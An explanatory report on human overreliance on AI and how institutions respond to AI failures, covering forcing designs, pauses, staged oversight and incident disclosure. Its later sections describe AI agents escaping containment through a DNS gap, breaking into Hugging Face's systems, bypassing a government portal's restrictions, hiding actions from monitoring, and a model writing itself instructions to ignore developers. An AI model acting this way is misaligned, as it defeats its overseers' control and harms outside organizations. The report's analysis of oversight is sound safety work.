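Feedback is slow or absent in much of the work people do with AI, so designers have also tried to make users think harder about each answer. They do this with cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt quick acceptance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

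Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Under the three designs, others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change their answer. Another group had no AI.

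| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| found it when the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. When the AI was right, the designs seem to have lowered success by about 5 points. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss nearly canceled the gain overall.

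On these rough figures, forcing produces more right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Many current systems are wrong less often than that, so forcing may lower the total number of right answers. It could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as when someone trusts software that has missed a bleed.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their results don't show that deciding first works better than waiting. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the order more directly. Participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and saw support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support distorted their judgments, particularly when they saw it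 first.

Designs that force people to think sometimes fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues similarly found that the people who most enjoyed such thinking were best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion. Forcing designs may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need them. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

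Even where forcing works at first, people may tire of it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports on an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks. Buçinca's participants answered only about a dozen questions with each design, but someone who makes 200 decisions a day might soon enter a careless first guess just to reveal the AI's answer.

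### Explanations and sources

Explanations often make wrong answers more convincing instead of helping people spot mistakes. *Who Does What?* suggests one reason. It found that when language models were asked to explain opposing decisions, their explanations were of similar quality and often used the same or similar text. An explanation that would sound equally good for either answer doesn't help the reader choose between them.

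Showing people how a model works has also had little measurable effect. Bohlen and colleagues gave some participants graphs of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's bike forecasts. Of those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Their average error was 109 bikes, compared with 116 for the others, and chance could easily explain both differences. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,300 participants, so a small benefit is still possible. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they started, so the graphs couldn't show when a particular forecast was likely to be wrong.

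Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, if a chatbot answers a legal question with three paragraphs of reasoning, the reader still has to research the law to check the answer. If it quotes the relevant clause and links to the statute, the reader can confirm in a minute that the clause exists and that the chatbot interpreted it correctly.

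Sources may be more useful than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike, while sources helped people rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. A good remedy should do both. This benefit depends on people opening the sources, since a list of unread links could falsely reassure them just as a fluent explanation could.

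### Stated uncertainty

An AI could also say when it is unsure. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI and reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty (such as "I'm not sure, but") helped reduce it. Explanations designed to help users check an answer also helped, as did having the AI criticize its own output.

A chatbot that hedged every sentence would reduce overreliance, but it would also put people off its correct answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If the marks cover 8 of the 10 errors, a user can find those 8 by checking only the 20 marked answers. If the marks fall at random, the user finds about 2 errors with the same number of checks and accepts the other 8 with more confidence than if nothing had been marked.

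Misleading confidence also does lasting harm, as it did in the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Before showing users which answers a model marks as uncertain, a developer should therefore test whether the model's errors are concentrated among those answers.

Even useful signals of uncertainty may not change behavior. In Buçinca's experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only its suggestion and explanation. People can see from a percentage that an answer may be wrong, but not what to do about it. A message such as "check the dose against the label" might help more because it identifies what to check.

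### Practice with known failures

Showing people a system's errors before they depend on it could prevent both naive trust and later shock. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't. But this training didn't reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, and the experiment was small.

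General training in AI may not be enough to protect people from its errors. In one trial, all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so they might have done even worse without the course.

Practice could cause overcorrection if it makes the system seem to fail more often than it does. A trainer who wants people to see five different errors might show them ten cases, half of them wrong, from a system that is right 95% of the time. Trainees should learn the real error rate as well as what the errors look like. They also need to practice on plausible errors, because they would probably notice absurd ones anyway.

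### Apologies and trust repair

After a failure, a developer can try to regain people's trust with an apology, an explanation or a promise. In Guo's block-building experiment, combining all three restored trust in a robot that had given a wrong instruction, but restoring trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to warrant it.

A chatbot's apology is weak evidence that the developer has fixed a fault. Chatbots often apologize as soon as a user objects, whether or not the answer was wrong, and the apology doesn't repair whatever caused the error. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is fixed. If the chatbot would apologize in the same words either way, the estimate should stay at 50%. But if the user then asks ten questions of the kind that the faulty version got wrong half the time, and all ten answers are right, the chance that the fault is gone rises to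 more than 99%, assuming that a repaired version would get all of them right.

After a failure, a provider helps users more by explaining which uses the fault affected than by apologizing or saying that it takes accuracy seriously. For example, a user who learns that an assistant misread handwritten dates because of a faulty update can keep using it on typed forms and test it on handwriting.

### Which remedies improve judgment

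Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions, so it can't show whether a remedy keeps working after people get used to it. Longer experiments with language models are possible. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. But that study compared ways of personalizing the chatbot, and relationship advice seldom has a right answer to score reliance against. Testing whether a remedy lasts would require a similar schedule, tasks with known answers, and a visible AI failure partway through.

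Ranked by how well they help people tell good advice from bad, and not by how much they increase use, the remedies come out roughly as follows:

| Remedy | Evidence that it improves judgment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| prompt feedback on accuracy | good: people relied more on accurate advisers and less on inaccurate ones | often unavailable, and doesn't identify the next error |
| deciding first, and other forcing designs | fair: people followed less wrong advice | may also reduce use of right advice, and failed in some settings |
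| sources and easily checked explanations | fair: people accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting right ones | works only if people check |
| stated uncertainty | mixed: reduced overreliance in some studies | depends on whether the AI is unsure in the right places |
| practice with known failures | limited: people checked more | may not stop them from following wrong advice |
| showing real improvement | limited: reliance moved closer to the right level in one experiment | a label can produce the same effect without any improvement |
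| slight adjustments to the output | weak: accuracy rose mainly because people used a better forecaster | people rarely corrected the worst errors |
| explanations that are hard to check | poor: people trusted right and wrong answers alike | can make errors more persuasive |
| apologies and reports of popularity | none: they raise trust or use | work as well for a bad system as for a good one |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain because few experiments have compared these remedies on the same task. Adjustable outputs would rank near the top if the aim were to get people to use a system known to outperform them. For people who also have to catch the system's errors, a sensible combination is to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, check the AI's sources when the two disagree, and record which answer was right on each kind of task.

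## What institutions can do to respond in proportion

An employee can check an AI's sources and record its errors, but managers, regulators and developers decide whether a system stays in use after it fails. They often have to decide within days, when they know least about the cause and are most exposed to blame. An institution can reduce that pressure by settling parts of the decision before a failure and leaving others until someone has investigated.

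### Pausing with conditions for restart

In autumn 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and stated what the pause covered and what would end it. On September 20, an AI agent in training was working on a search task that should have given it access only to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and used it to send a question to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and someone halted the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

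OpenAI later widened the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming (having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses).

The breadth of the pause seems justified. OpenAI's safety argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The escape disproved the first assumption, and other training runs presumably relied on the same network restrictions.

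OpenAI resumed training on October 1. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions.

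Those discoveries are the best evidence that the pause was worthwhile. If OpenAI had restarted training as soon as it closed the DNS gap, it would have been training its models behind barriers that still had holes. It could have run the same tests without pausing, but a model in training might have found the holes first.

The plan was weak because its second condition set no measurable standard. "More red-teaming" could mean a day or a month, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. A company that falls behind its competitors each day it pauses has a reason to become confident early.

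Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, made a similar point about OpenAI's separate decision that week to withhold a new model from release. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he welcomed the move but said that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI has a safety advisory group that can review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them, but both belong to the organization that wants to restart.

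Outside testers can find problems that a company misses. BNN Bloomberg also reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. A stronger restart condition would require a named outside tester to confirm the repair. This would take longer, and the tester would need deep access to the company's systems.

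The September halt was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expects to pause again. Repeated pauses can still follow a consistent policy, as when a developer stops whenever its containment fails and restarts whenever it passes the same test.

### Limits set before a failure

OpenAI had set a limit of this kind before the September escape. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI introduced in August. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

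A month later, the alert arrived on time, but the run continued for about five times as long as the procedure allowed, which shows that a limit is of little use without a reliable way to enforce it.

OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room", which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's detailed summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and the output also stops if the Control Room itself goes down. The company now trains its most capable models without internet access and keeps testing the barriers with its strongest models.

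For a system already in everyday use, the human error rate is a natural basis for setting a limit on errors. Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss an average of eight bleeds a year without scan-reading software and three with it. If the board suspends the software after any missed bleed, there is a 95% chance it will do so within a year, even if the software is working as well as expected. If the board waits for eight misses in a year, the chance of a needless suspension falls to about 1%. If the software then deteriorates until the radiologists miss an average of 12 bleeds a year, the board still has about a 91% chance of suspending it within the year.

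The hospital should investigate each missed bleed as it happens instead of waiting for eight. The eight-miss limit determines only when the number of misses is itself a reason to stop using the software. A written limit also protects the board from blame. When a family asks why the hospital kept the software after the first miss, the board can point to a rule it adopted before anyone knew whose bleeds the software would miss.

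Institutions should not always wait for a set number of failures before acting. If an attacker can repeat an exploit at will, one case is enough to justify suspending whatever it affects. A lower error rate than people's may not make a system acceptable either. When staff at Michigan's unemployment agency took part in fraud findings, 44% of the findings were wrong. Software that was wrong 40% of the time would have done better, but nobody should accuse people of fraud on evidence that unreliable. Institutions therefore need an absolute limit on error rates as well as a comparison with people.

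Limits also give people a reason to cheat. A hospital that wants to keep its software could classify a missed bleed as one that no radiologist would have seen. A developer could train its system on the cases in the test. Barez warns that better results on the tests where a problem appeared don't necessarily mean the developer has solved it, and he asks for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Limits based on monitoring would also miss any actions hidden by an exploit like the one METR and Redwood found. Institutions can reduce these risks by having outsiders grade a random sample of cases and replacing the test cases regularly, though neither measure would stop a determined cheat who controls the records.

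### Loosening oversight by stages

An institution that isn't ready to trust a system can let it work under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah began a pilot of this kind on October 5, 2026, allowing an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the supervision changes:

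| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| first 100 | approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| up to the 500th | reviews decisions afterwards |
| after the 500th | checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from mistakes while the state learns how often the AI makes them.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

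Reaching the 500th patient also shows only that the AI has been busy. The number of errors should determine whether supervision loosens, and the same evidence should be able to tighten it again. Suppose the weekly sample is 20 prescriptions and the AI normally gets 2% wrong, until an update raises that to 10%. The state could return to approving every prescription after one, two or three errors in a week's sample:

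| Errors in a week that restore full approval | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| one | 3 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| two | 17 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| three | 141 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

If a single error restored full approval, alarms would be almost constant. Waiting for two errors delays detection by only about half a week and causes far fewer false alarms. The choice between two and three errors depends on how much harm a wrong acne prescription does and how burdensome a period of full approval is.

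Institutions should tighten supervision after some events, even before any errors appear. A new version of the AI, a new drug on its list or a new group of patients each makes the old record less informative. The team described earlier does this by checking every output for a week after each software update. After a serious injury, institutions should also require approval of every output until someone has found the cause, even if the sampled outputs look normal.

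Reviewers in staged schemes may approve more over time because people want to reach the next stage and reviewers get used to agreeing. In the study of code review on GitHub, people approved more of the AI's changes as they gained experience, though better code may have been part of the reason. If Utah's physicians came to notice only half of the AI's errors, a true error rate of 10% would look like 5%. The two-error rule would then take nearly four weeks to detect the change instead of less than two.

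An institution can test its reviewers by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the sample they check, while making sure that none reaches a patient. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A physician could also write a prescription for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. The state could then compare the AI's choice with an independent judgment, and if someone else graded both, it would also learn how often physicians make mistakes.

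OpenAI's November document describes stages that depend on a review instead of a count. According to 日本時事新聞, a model starts in a sealed research environment, moves to use by staff and then goes to the public, with a safety review before each move. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised during staff use. If the evidence falls short of its standard, the company may stop training or withhold the release. Reviewers can consider more than a count can capture, but they can also more easily rationalize approval.

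### Finding causes and assigning blame

Aviation has separate processes for learning from a failure and for deciding who should be held responsible. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA can't punish them, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

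The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It can demand evidence, but it doesn't fine airlines or write safety rules, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. International rules likewise make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. Courts and regulators can still punish people in separate proceedings. After Uber's fatal 2018 crash, the board examined the software, the disabled braking system and the inattentive operator, while prosecutors handled the criminal case against the operator.

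Separating the search for causes from blame helps people respond in proportion, because once they know what caused a failure, they can judge how far their distrust should extend. It allows regulators to apply an airworthiness directive to one design and leave other aircraft flying. Flying has become much safer under this system, but aircraft and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from this separation.

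AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misconduct by its models and announced a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, will take longer, though these may well be the ones outsiders most need to hear about quickly.

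The new deadlines would be a considerable improvement. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg.

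The procedure is voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. A 2025 California law gave large developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defined these mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a model inventing earnings data or hiding a mistake may not count.

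OpenAI employees who report incidents report them to their own employer, which has an interest in how those incidents look. Fried and Sabin say that employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Pilots can report incidents to NASA, which neither employs nor punishes them. An equivalent for AI would be a body outside the companies that accepts confidential reports from their staff, removes identifying details and warns other developers about the faults they describe.

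Independent investigation has also begun, with METR and Redwood Research each publishing findings on the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) thanks OpenAI for sharing broader sets of data, which it says made the work much more valuable. OpenAI deserves the thanks, but unlike aviation investigators, METR depended on the company's cooperation, and a less willing company could have refused. The US Senate has also opened an investigation of the attack, so a developer that discloses a failure may be supplying evidence to people who want to punish it. If disclosure brings only punishment, other developers will disclose less.

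More reporting can cause overcorrection. When a company starts looking for incidents and publishing them, the number of known failures rises even if its models behave no worse. In one of OpenAI's six cases, an unreleased model summarized its own work and included instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI identified 27 such summaries, but readers can't judge how common the behavior was without knowing how many summaries the model wrote in total. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has the same limit because people choose what to report, and its staff warn against using its counts to estimate how often something happens. Reports are good for finding causes, but an institution needs a random sample, like Utah's weekly one, to estimate a rate.

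### Review dates for bans

A ban without an end date can outlast the reasons for it, because the people who stopped using a system no longer see whether it has improved. Setting a review date forces the institution to reconsider the ban, as New York's one-year moratorium in schools is meant to do.

What happens to a ban if nobody acts by its review date matters more than the date itself. The ban can lapse unless officials renew it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it, or continue until officials lift it, which puts the burden on those who want to end it. Lapsing is the better default if the worst likely result is a poor essay or a wasted afternoon. If a failure could kill many people, the ban should continue until someone shows that the fault is gone, even if it sometimes lasts too long.

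When officials impose a ban, they also need to decide what evidence they will use to review it, and assign someone to collect that evidence. Otherwise they will know little more at the review than they did at the start, and they will probably follow the public mood at the time. For a banned sepsis alert, a hospital could run the software in the background and compare its warnings with what happened to patients.

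A fixed date may also be too slow for AI. Developers release new models several times a year, so a ban with a two-year review could, for most of that time, apply to products that no longer exist. An institution could let a developer request an earlier review by submitting a new version and paying for an independent test. It would have to limit these requests, because a developer that can keep retaking a test will eventually pass by luck. If a faulty system has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has about a 41% chance of passing at least one of five.

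### The EU's oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias among overseers but not underreliance. Its strictest rule covers AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For most such uses, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Some of the article's requirements indirectly counter underreliance. Overseers must understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations and be able to interpret its output correctly, which should lead them to reject fewer good answers. The article also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

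There are reasons for the imbalance. The article covers systems that can seriously harm people who never chose to use them, and sellers already have a strong incentive to warn against underuse. An explicit duty to avoid underreliance could also pressure a nervous overseer to approve the system's output. But the imbalance gives organizations a reason to keep evidence of only one kind of error. They could correct this without a change in the law by recording how often overseers were right to override the system and how often they were wrong.

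Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organizations that have reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform its provider and the authorities. The article sets no conditions for restarting the system, so organizations would do well to write their own before a failure occurs.

### Testing the designs

Few of these designs have been compared with an alternative. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can set conditions and restart within two weeks, but no one can observe what would have happened if it had kept training. Aviation's methods have a long record, but in an industry where engineers can usually trace a failure to a part or a procedure. Investigators may not find as clear a cause when a language model misbehaves.

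Staged oversight would be fairly easy to test. A state could randomly assign some clinics to loosen supervision after a fixed number of patients and others to loosen it only once the error rate is low, then compare how many harmful prescriptions reached patients in each group and how many hours physicians spent on reviews. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can run such an experiment during its ordinary work.

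Preset limits are harder to test because serious failures are rare. Researchers could instead give hospital boards a simulated failure and ask whether they would suspend the software. Half the boards would agree on a limit beforehand. In each half, some boards would see strong evidence of a fault, such as the same miss on ten similar scans, while others would see one ordinary miss with a lot of alarming news coverage. If limits only make boards more tolerant, boards with one will suspend the software less often in both cases. If limits improve judgment, those boards will keep the software after the ordinary miss but still suspend it when the evidence of a fault is strong.
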